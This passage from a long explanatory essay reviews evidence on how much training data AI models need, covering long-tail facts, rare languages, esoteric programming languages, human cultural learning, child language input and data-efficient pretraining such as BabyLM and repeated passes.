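The models in the other columns need far fewer examples. With 400 million pairs, the same network scores 57 percent on concepts with 10 to 100 examples, instead of 32 percent. Pictures of other things evidently helped, although the strict counting method may have missed some relevant examples. The score also rises more slowly, by about 6 points for each tenfold increase in examples. The larger network would need about 28,000 examples of the snake to reach 80 percent.

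Rare concepts may also be inherently harder to recognize. The 290 rarest in the study include many kinds of warbler and airliner, and telling an Airbus A300 from an A310 is hard even for someone with plenty of pictures. The trend held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and again when they repeated the analysis with 30 million computer-generated examples. These checks rule out some other explanations, but they don't control for how hard each concept is to recognize.

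Changing how often a model sees the same concept gives more convincing evidence. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) showed a CLIP-style model the rare concepts in its training data more often. The model beat the standard method on rare concepts after seeing half as many examples in total, and did almost as well on common ones.

Udandarao and colleagues read their result as evidence of very poor sample efficiency. The study gives some support to both sides of the dispute, because competence follows coverage, as the knowledge side expects, but a learner that needs a million pictures of a snake could clearly learn more efficiently.

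### Facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did a similar study with quiz questions. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000, which is again about 10 points per tenfold increase.

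They also checked whether the questions about rare facts were harder. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on those questions. The team then took a sample of questions, deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30 percent of the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Since both models answered the same questions, this is good evidence that frequency itself matters.

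More recent studies find the same relation but add some qualifications. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) confirmed it for several models whose training text is public. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone didn't determine which facts a model with a billion weights learned or forgot. It may also matter when a fact first appeared in training and whether the text refers to things by name. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tested whether further training could teach models updated facts. The models briefly learned facts about places and people that had appeared often in their training text, but learned almost nothing about obscure ones. This fits Lenat's claim that learning depends on what one already knows.

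### Larger models and reasoning

Larger models remember rarer things. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations in the version with 8 billion weights and 806 in the version with 405 billion. For 16 models of known size, they fitted

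$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in billions, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. By this formula, making a model ten times as large helps as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by $10^{1.48/0.46}$, or about 1,600.

The largest open model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. But the second task is also harder, because the model has to find ten relevant papers among very few. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between this model's scores and the size of the literature was 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Smith and colleagues think this is because the model got nearly everything right. If so, the relation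 still holds, and a test with more obscure topics would show it.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gave such a test to 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The 1,400 questions range from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among open models, scores rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Some of this relation is built into the test, because Li sorted the questions by which of six models, from small to very large, could answer them. The best models answered over 80 percent of the questions overall but only about 22 to 28 percent in the most obscure group.

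Li also found that newer models recall obscure facts little better than older models of the same size. Among models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been about 15 points a year if factual recall had followed the trend others have reported for reasoning tests, where the number of weights needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months. Li's explanation is that models can compress a procedure but need space to store each arbitrary fact, such as the year someone founded a small museum. Better training methods therefore seem to have made models more skilled without letting them store more facts per weight.

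Reasoning before answering can help a model recall what it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the leading models had stored nearly all of the facts but often failed to recall them. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall without it, and helped especially with rare ones. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), the extra text lets the model do more computation, and recalling related facts can lead it to the right one. If the model recalls false facts while reasoning, its final answer gets worse.

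Reinforcement learning has a similar effect even when the model answers immediately. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models often did as well with one or two attempts after training as they had with 16 or 32 before it. The training questions shared no facts with the test, so the models must have become better at using what they already knew.

These results suggest that some of the apparent shortage of knowledge is a problem of recall, which a better training method can reduce. But reasoning can't recover knowledge that a model never stored. In Li's comparison of 30 models with and without reasoning, reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average but didn't help on the most obscure questions.

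### Common and rare versions of a task

Frequency in the training data can affect a model's skills as well as its knowledge of facts. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple tasks whose rules don't depend on how common the answer is. In one, the model had to restore the original order of a text in which each "the" or "a" had swapped places with the word before it. Both models did better when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence than when it was an unlikely string of words. The same happened with a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-4's accuracy on the cipher as 51 percent for likely sentences and 13 percent for unlikely sequences.

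The shift cipher also allows a good control for difficulty. People online often shift letters by 13 places to hide the answer to a puzzle, but they rarely shift them by 12. The procedure is the same for both shifts, so a system that had learned the general procedure should do equally well on them.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did far better than earlier models on the rare versions of tasks. At first it seemed to handle common and rare versions equally well, but the difference returned on harder tests. For example, when all the words began with the letter *i*, o1 was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used many more tokens than for first letters.

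The effect of unlikely answers hardly shrank. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely, a gap at least as wide as GPT-4's. Reinforcement learning had made the model much better overall without removing its bias toward familiar text. Later reasoning models may have reduced this bias further, and a model that can run a short program could avoid the problem entirely.

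### Learning a language from a grammar book

Rare languages test whether a model can make up for missing training data by reading. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written text, but a linguist has described it in detail in a book. The benchmark Machine Translation from One Book tests how well a model can translate when given this description. According to *SIEVE* (2026), a medium-sized version of the book is about 50,000 tokens long and comes with about 375 pairs of translated sentences.

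*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that the original 2024 test produced a score of 45.8 for translation into Kalamang, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, scored 59.1, higher than the human score. This looked like strong evidence that a model could learn a language from instructions alone.

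A grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples. One passage explains that a noun formed with one ending can take a further ending, and the next gives a Kalamang sentence with its translation, "He gathered the village people." *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested the explanations and examples separately to see which helped. According to *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), the 2024 paper found that the models made little use of the grammar descriptions and relied on the translated examples.

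So the models learned Kalamang from data, though from few examples. That is impressive sample efficiency for systems already trained on many other languages. However, they were poor at using stated rules.

How quickly models could become competent in more languages depends partly on whether they can learn from a grammar's explanations or need translated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* notes that 1,904 languages have a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages. Models that could learn from the explanations might improve in nearly all of those languages at once, but if they need translated sentences, someone has to collect enough of them for each language.

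So far the method has had moderate success elsewhere. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes a follow-up on 16 languages, in which translations into English made with a dictionary and a full grammar book were "almost usable" for languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang.

Models are also getting better at rare languages without being given a grammar book. In *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores for languages with little online text rose from 0.33 for the earliest models tested to about 0.74 for the best recent ones, and the gap between these languages and common ones narrowed. Developers may have found more text in these languages, or the models may be transferring more from other languages, but the scores can't show which. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) still describes large gaps in quality between common and rare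 languages.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming makes the comparison easier, because a tester can set the same problem in any language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. All five languages can in principle compute anything that Python can, and the models received each language's full documentation.

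| Language | Public projects on GitHub | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The best result came from GPT-5.4, which could run its Befunge programs, see what went wrong and try up to five times. It solved 9 problems, all from the easiest of four groups. Adding three worked examples to the documentation raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

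Sharma and Chopra attribute the failure mainly to scarce training data. They point out that models can solve very hard mathematical problems and write good code in Rust, which is less common than Python, so difficulty alone shouldn't reduce their scores to nearly zero. But by their own counts, the number of projects in each of the five strange languages hardly predicts the score. Befunge has fewer projects than Whitespace but the best results of the five. Five languages are too few to be sure, but how awkward a language is seems to affect scores at least as much as how rare it is.

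Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that their test can't separate the two causes. They suggest inventing small languages of equal complexity and varying how much of each a model sees in training. That would be a much better experiment because it would directly change the training data for a skill, as Kandpal and colleagues did for facts by deleting documents.

In an informal human comparison, one of the two researchers wrote correct solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the same documentation and an interpreter to run the programs. A skilled programmer could therefore learn these languages from a manual, given enough time. The models had at most five attempts and could not run programs in other languages. With ordinary tools, a model might write a Python program to produce the Brainfuck code, as a programmer probably would. OpenAI has released stronger models since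 GPT-5.4.

The failure resembles what Byrnes predicts for a model that has to learn linear algebra from a textbook. But it's weaker evidence for his view than it seems, because Brainfuck involves no deep new concepts. The difficulty is carrying out a long series of tiny steps without a mistake.

### Skills that carry over

None of these studies shows that a model needs separate training data for every task. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models reason with procedures they learned from text. A procedure covers far more cases than a fact does. Someone who has learned long division can divide two numbers that nobody has ever written down together. Similarly, language models have produced mathematical proofs that weren't in their training data.

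Li's results fit this distinction, since training recipes have improved skills much faster than the storage of facts. Skills also carry over better when the new task resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier test with Pyth, a very compact language derived from Python, in which worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 percent. The models could apply their knowledge of Python to Pyth, but it was little help with Befunge.

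Image models can likewise combine things they have only seen apart. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on pictures of objects that had never appeared together in its training data. How often each object had appeared separately predicted how well the model did. The training data still had to cover the individual objects, but this is a much smaller requirement than covering every pair. Udandarao's 4,029 concepts can form about 8 million pairs.

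This works less well when the parts don't combine consistently. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that black looks much the same on a pair of shoes and on a horse, so a model can recognize unusual combinations of color and object. But "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". People also seldom mention such relations in captions because they seem too obvious or unimportant, so a bigger collection of the same kind of caption has the same gap. Lenat similarly worried that ordinary writing leaves out common sense, although language models have largely overcome that problem.

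A model that can look things up needs its training data to cover even less. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, the models did better on questions about rare facts than on questions about common ones. An ordinary search program that had to find the paragraph itself also helped a lot, though it was slightly worse at finding rare facts. The limit on how many isolated facts a model's weights can hold may therefore not matter much.

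Reading helped models much less when they had to learn a whole system of rules, such as Kalamang grammar or Befunge. Training may be able to change this. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* uses reinforcement learning to teach models to make better use of the dictionaries, grammar and examples they are given. If that skill carried over from languages to manuals in general, a single improvement in training could raise competence in every well-documented field. It would help much less with knowledge that nobody has written down, such as most of what a robot would need to know to handle objects.

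## What human learning and culture show

People are better learners than the models that failed at EsoLang-Bench, and both sides of the dispute cite human learning as evidence. Those who think an algorithm is missing point out that children learn from seeing and hearing very little, while those who stress knowledge point out that most of what a child comes to know depends on earlier generations.

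### The comparison with chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about 6 million years ago. Human brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts. Yet people live on every continent and have been to the moon, and the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends largely on human decisions.

Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects. In a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he argued that human abilities grew quickly without natural selection speeding up, because one useful change happened to put another within reach, and then another. He acknowledged that this was a single case, produced by a process very different from human engineering.

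Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that people's main advantage was accumulating insights through culture. Language made it easier to pass skills on accurately, while free hands and wider travels gave people more use for those skills. He thought culture gives only minor benefits until it has enough support, and that chimpanzees never reached that point. He also noted that whatever first set humans apart sped up growth in the population they could support, but didn't immediately increase it. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) similarly describes the human lead as developing gradually and accelerating in recent centuries, through culture as much as biology.

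A simple model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction $r$ of the skills $K$ it inherits, invents $n$ skills from scratch, and adds $g$ more for every skill it inherited:

$$K_{t+1}=(r+g)K_t+n$$

With invented values of $r=0.95$, $g=0.02$ and $n=1$, knowledge levels off at about 33 skills. If the young copy their elders slightly better, so that $r=0.99$, then $r+g$ exceeds 1 and knowledge no longer levels off. It grows slowly at first, from 33 skills to 47 after ten generations, but reaches about 260 after a hundred and about 19,000 after five hundred.

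The model fits both readings, since a small improvement in the learner has large effects but culture produces nearly all of them. Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic in 2008 to suggest how an AI might improve itself. His example was the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one more, but in that reactor each led to 1.0006, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore both expect thresholds, but Hanson's feedback loop runs through a whole population over many generations, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it could run inside one machine.

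Culture can't fully explain human abilities, because chimpanzees raised among people don't absorb human culture. In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki at home like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Vocal anatomy explains some of this, but chimpanzees that learned hand signs didn't get far with grammar either. Some inborn difference lets children use what a culture offers. Researchers disagree about whether that difference is a generally better way of thinking or mainly a better way of learning from others.

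### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. In one, the experimenter moved a reward between cups and the participant had to follow it. The social tasks involved communicating, copying a solution and working out what someone was trying to do. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

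| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, but about twice as good on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, which help children develop the rest of human thinking. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

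They also mention that the human specialty might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, because the children did better on the causal tasks that didn't require handling a tool. That would be closer to Yudkowsky's view. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children had matched them on physical tasks in a quarter of the time, and the children still had most of their learning ahead of them. They could have caught up so quickly because they had better teachers or because they were faster learners.

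Later work raises doubts about the test. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which did about as well as the apes despite their smaller brains. The chimpanzees beat the macaques at spatial understanding and tool use but not at any social task. *The lemur baseline* found no difference on the social tasks among seven nonhuman species, from chimpanzees to mouse lemurs. Either social thinking hardly changed among these primates until humans appeared, or the tasks are too closely suited to people to reveal differences among other species. Schmitt and colleagues note that the tasks were designed around human skills, so the scores may underestimate the other species. The original experiment is good evidence that toddlers are unusually good at learning from people, but weaker evidence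 that they have no other advantage.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the most prominent proponent of the view that culture explains human success. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) rejects the "myth of the heroic brain", the idea that people are smart because of the algorithms or raw processing power of individual brains. Henrich's best-known evidence concerns explorers who had ordinary human brains but lacked local knowledge.

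*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes Sir John Franklin's search for the Northwest Passage in the 1840s. His two ships got stuck in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and the name of the island's main harbor means "lots of fat". Living there required knowing, for example, how to sew waterproof boots, burn seal fat in a stone lamp without soot, and find the holes where seals come up to breathe. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned such skills from the Netsilik, and his crew survived.

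The archaeologists Park and Stenton give a different explanation of Franklin's disaster in *Too far from shore*. Six similar British expeditions lost an average of only 1.67 percent of their men a year, even though they didn't live as the Inuit did. They spent the winter close to land, where they could hunt, whereas Franklin's ships were at least 20 kilometers out. His crews had little fresh food for about 21 months and probably developed beriberi, a thiamine (vitamin B1) deficiency that makes walking painful. There were seals around the ships, but the sailors didn't know how to hunt them through the ice.

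This weakens Henrich's argument but doesn't refute it. The British could live in the Arctic with the ships, guns and stored food their own culture gave them, and died when these were no longer enough. The case is a poor test of whether intelligent people could work out how to live there, because sick and starving men had little chance to experiment.

The case of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861, is better evidence. Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* reports that they and their companion John King ran out of supplies after seven months in the desert. They saw Aboriginal people making bread from nardoo, a fern, and lived mainly on it, but grew weaker even though they seemed to be eating enough. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* explains that nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down thiamine. The local Yandruwandha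 removed the enzyme when they prepared the plant, but the explorers didn't. Burke and Wills died, and King survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

Intelligence helps little in such a case because the harm appears slowly and looks like exhaustion. The Yandruwandha didn't need to know about thiamine for their method to work. *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2016) gives a similar example from the Amazon, where people scrape, grate, soak and boil manioc roots and then leave them for two days. This removes cyanide, but few of the people who do it have ever seen cyanide poisoning.

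A population can also lose such knowledge. In the 1820s, an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of Greenland seems to have killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. Boyd and colleagues report that the survivors remembered these things but couldn't make them, and went without them for about 40 years, until other Inuit arrived. Genes and brains can't have changed much in that time, so this is strong evidence that losing knowledge alone can reduce what people can do.

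### What culture needs from individuals

Somebody still had to discover how to prepare nardoo. *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog post on Henrich's work, agrees that no single clever person reasoned out such techniques, but says Henrich does little to explain how "cultural evolution" produced them.

Copying alone does not make a population better off. Henrich and McElreath describe a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers in which individuals either learn for themselves or copy others, which takes less effort. Copiers do well while they are rare. As they become common, fewer individuals notice when conditions change, and more of the copied behavior is out of date. The two groups end up doing equally well, and the population does no better than it would without copying. Copying helps the whole population only if it makes individual learning more efficient or lets people build on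 discoveries that nobody could make alone in a lifetime.

*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* adds that populations whose members know too little can't support reliable social learning, because nobody's behavior is worth copying. If so, Hanson's threshold depends partly on how capable each individual is, and better learners might get a species past it.

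Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports Henrich's view that human brains tripled in size because people had more and more cultural knowledge to store. Yudkowsky infers from the same growth that improvements in the brain's design must have made additional tissue more valuable, much as the transformer made additional compute more valuable. He reasons that a more efficient brain could otherwise have done the same work with less tissue. Both explanations could be true, and brain size alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

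Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, are sympathetic to Henrich but think he never says precisely what cultural learning is. Many of his examples, such as copying successful individuals, also occur in other animals. They suggest that some of the skills people use to learn from each other may be products of culture that children pick up from adults. In that case, part of the human learning algorithm is accumulated knowledge, like the methods a neural network stores in its weights.

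### How much a child hears

Children also need far less language than a language model does. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) puts the amount at 2 to 7 million words a year, based on all-day recordings in American homes by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017). At the upper figure, a child hears 84 million words by age 12.

Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 12,500 times as many as the child hears. Alibaba's technical report for Qwen3 gives a training set of 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 320,000 times what the child hears. A teenager who reads a lot might add a few million words a year, which hardly changes the comparison.

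These ratios exaggerate the child's advantage, because the model learns much more than the child does. Qwen3's corpus covers over a hundred languages as well as law, medicine and programming, and no 12-year-old could pass exams in all of them. On a single ability, such as following a story or learning the rules of an unfamiliar game, the child would often still be far more sample-efficient, but probably not by a factor of 320,000.

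Children also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has therefore received

$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times2\times10^{6}\approx1.2\times10^{14}\text{ bytes}$$

through the eyes alone. At four bytes per token, Qwen3's text comes to about $1.4\times10^{14}$ bytes, so by this count a small child has seen about as much data as the model has read.

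But most of those bytes are repetitive, since a child who looks at a wall for a minute learns little more than in the first second. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well without this visual data. Landau and Gleitman (1985), in *Language and Experience*, found that they even give sensible meanings to words such as "look" and "see". This suggests that the quantity of visual data isn't what makes children good at learning language. It doesn't show that a child could learn from text alone, because blind children still have touch, hearing and people who talk to them about what they are doing.

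The quality of a child's data may matter more than the quantity. A child can drop a cup to see what happens, or ask what a word means and get an answer that suits what she already knows. Parents and schools also teach things in a helpful order. Some of the child's apparent efficiency therefore comes from choosing what to learn next, which a better algorithm might imitate, and some comes from teachers who already have the knowledge.

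### What a genome can hold

Lenat and Feigenbaum's answer about babies was that evolution had already prepared their brains, and the same answer applies to these comparisons. Brains have been evolving for over 500 million years, so evolution might be like pretraining, with childhood as a short final stage of training.

The size of the genome limits how much information about the brain it can carry. It has about 3.1 billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 775 million bytes. Much of it seems to do little. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves 8.2 percent of it, or about 64 million bytes, and much of that concerns the rest of the body. An adult brain has something like $10^{14}$ connections. Recording one bit about each would take 12.5 trillion bytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome.

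Genes therefore can't specify every connection in a brain or contain a large store of facts. Cyc's 30 million assertions would fit into 64 million bytes only if each took up about two bytes. The limit is approximate, because the egg and the womb also influence development and some unpreserved stretches of DNA may matter. But evolution can't have passed on anything like a training corpus, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience and other people.

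The limit of 64 million bytes is far too loose to show that the brain's learning algorithm is simple. The code of nanoGPT, which is short enough to support a similar argument about machine learning, has 40 bytes per line. At that rate, 64 million bytes would be 1.6 million lines, which leaves room for thousands of special-purpose mechanisms as well as a simple general learner.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives only a loose idea of how complex the human brain's design is. The two genomes differ by about 35 million single letters, and about half of those changes arose in the human lineage. Listing the human changes would take roughly 23 million bytes, and most of them probably have no effect. The changes that matter for thinking could be few and simple. But they modified a brain that could already see, remember, plan and control a body, so they don't show that the whole design is simple.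 AI developers also have to reproduce whatever matters in the part of the design that humans share with chimpanzees.

Small inborn biases could also greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In a standard result from learning theory, the number of examples that guarantees finding the right rule among $H$ possibilities, to a given accuracy, grows roughly in proportion to $\ln H$. A learner with $2^{1000}$ possible rules therefore needs about a tenth as many examples as one with $2^{10000}$. Evolution might achieve such a reduction with a few simple biases, such as expecting objects to still exist when they are out of sight, or paying attention to faces. Such biases take up little space in a genome, but evolution may have taken millions of generations to find the right ones.

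In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues for this kind of inborn structure. He points out that many animals can do a lot soon after birth, and argues that the genome is so small that evolution has to find compact rules for wiring a brain. In his view, those rules explain more of animals' abilities than clever learning algorithms do. Byrnes's observation that the cortex consists of many similar units favors a simpler general learner, at least in that part of the brain. The genome's size makes a vast store of inborn knowledge very unlikely, but it can't show whether researchers need one elegant algorithm or a long list of well-chosen biases.

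### Learning what others already know

A good student can learn calculus in a year. Mathematicians took about 1,900 years to get from Archimedes' methods for finding areas to the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. The student doesn't need to be more intelligent than they were, because other people have already discarded the dead ends, chosen good notation and written exercises. The student's speed therefore shows how fast a person can absorb knowledge, not how fast a person can discover it.

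An AI system with a child's sample efficiency would start in the student's position, because it could read nearly everything people have written. Franklin's fate therefore isn't a good reason to think it would stay ignorant. People who think an algorithm is missing expect such a system to catch up with human experts quickly, and in well-documented fields it plausibly could. With skills that people mostly pass on by showing each other, it would be more like the Polar Inuit, who knew what a kayak was for but couldn't build one.

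Human learning provides much less evidence about how fast the system would advance once it had caught up. People with no teacher can sometimes create a lot. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no common sign language, began to develop one after a new school brought many of them together in the late 1970s. They did this without a finished language to copy, but they needed each other, and the language became more systematic as younger children joined and learned from older ones.

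An AI system might get around some of the limits on human culture. Copies of one model can share everything it has learned without teaching each other, so $r$ in the model of culture would be close to 1. But $g$ wouldn't necessarily be large, because reading faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. The first such system also wouldn't necessarily leave its rivals as far behind as humans left chimpanzees. Hanson attributes that gap to chimpanzees being unable to copy what people had learned, but competing AI developers can often copy what their rivals have learned.

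## How far better training can replace data

A child learns to talk from fewer than 100 million words. If machines could do the same, a shortage of data would matter much less. Researchers have been trying to get them to do so since 2023 in a contest called the BabyLM Challenge.

### Language on a child's budget

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains the current rules of the BabyLM contest. Contestants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and can choose the text. The model can go through its text about ten times. Contestants may use a second model as a teacher, but any text it generates counts towards the word limit. The organizers don't limit compute, partly because they doubt that the entries use more of it than a child's brain does.

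One of the main tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, did so 86.1 percent of the time, within 2.5 points of the human score, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). Warstadt and colleagues report that the 2023 winners had already scored higher on the contest's tests than Llama 2, which learned from trillions of words.

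The entries score much lower on tests of world knowledge. EWoK tests whether a model can pick the more plausible of two statements in a given situation. GPT-BERT scored 58.4 percent, where guessing gives 50, and most other entries scored close to guessing. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for the smaller category in September 2026. Ten leading models scored between 36.1 and 40.7 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5.

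Recent progress has been slow. In 2025 the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge retrained GPT-BERT under a new limit on repeated passes over the training data. Its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the 100-million-word category, while the winning entry averaged 58.4 (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). In September 2026 the top model in the 10-million-word category came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research by itself. That model scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best model from another team.

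Grammar may need little data because nearly every sentence illustrates it. But most facts appear in few sentences or none, and children learn much of how objects behave by handling them. Adding images to the training text hasn't filled these gaps so far. No entry trained on both has beaten the organizers' baseline, although few teams tried, and the image data they received may have limited their results.

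### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to train on less text is to repeat it. The 2023 study *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that four passes over a corpus were nearly as good as fresh text, and that gains continued to about 16 passes and were gone by about 40, according to a summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

A simple formula gives roughly this pattern. Suppose that each pass is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before. Then $k$ passes over $n$ tokens are worth

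$$n\,\frac{1-\delta^{k}}{1-\delta}$$

fresh tokens. If $\delta$ is 0.94, four passes are worth 3.7 times the corpus, 16 are worth 10.5 times, and 40 are worth 15.3 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.7 times.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the loss rises again after too many passes, although the formula implies that extra passes never do harm. By then the network has begun to overfit, memorizing quirks of its training text that don't help with new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds that the network still learns from repeated tokens at that point, but the harm from overfitting grows faster than the ratio of network size to unique text.

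Repetition also seems to be worth less when there is more text to begin with. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained networks of 14 million to 600 million weights and estimated the most that endless repetition could add, as a multiple $R^*$ of the corpus. For $D$ tokens and $N$ weights, they found

$$R^*\propto\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-0.42}N^{-0.41}$$

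The network's size nearly cancels out, so the ceiling on what repetition can add falls roughly as $D^{-0.42}$, where $D$ is the number of tokens in the corpus. With 20 tokens per weight, repeating a corpus of a billion tokens can add the equivalent of up to 11 times its size in new data, but the limit is only 4 times for a corpus of 12 billion. The formula gives a ceiling of about 0.6 times for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, though this is far beyond the range of the experiments. A leading developer might therefore gain little by training repeatedly on the whole web, while someone with a small specialized collection could gain a lot from repetition.

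### Heavier regularization, averaging and distillation

Pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how good a model can get from only 200 million tokens with unlimited compute.

Their first improvement was to use much more weight decay, a common form of regularization (a restraint on overfitting). It shrinks every weight $w$ slightly at each training step:

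$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta u$$

Here $u$ is the change the optimizer calculates from the data, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. A weight stays large only if the data repeatedly favor a large value, so weights that reflect coincidences in the data tend to shrink. Developers usually set $\lambda$ to 0.1, but the best value for the larger networks was 3.2. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that the data don't support halves in about 220 steps when $\lambda$ is 3.2, compared with 6,900 when it is 0.1.

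With the usual weight decay, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Stronger decay kept the loss falling as the networks grew, and the standard recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the largest of these networks.

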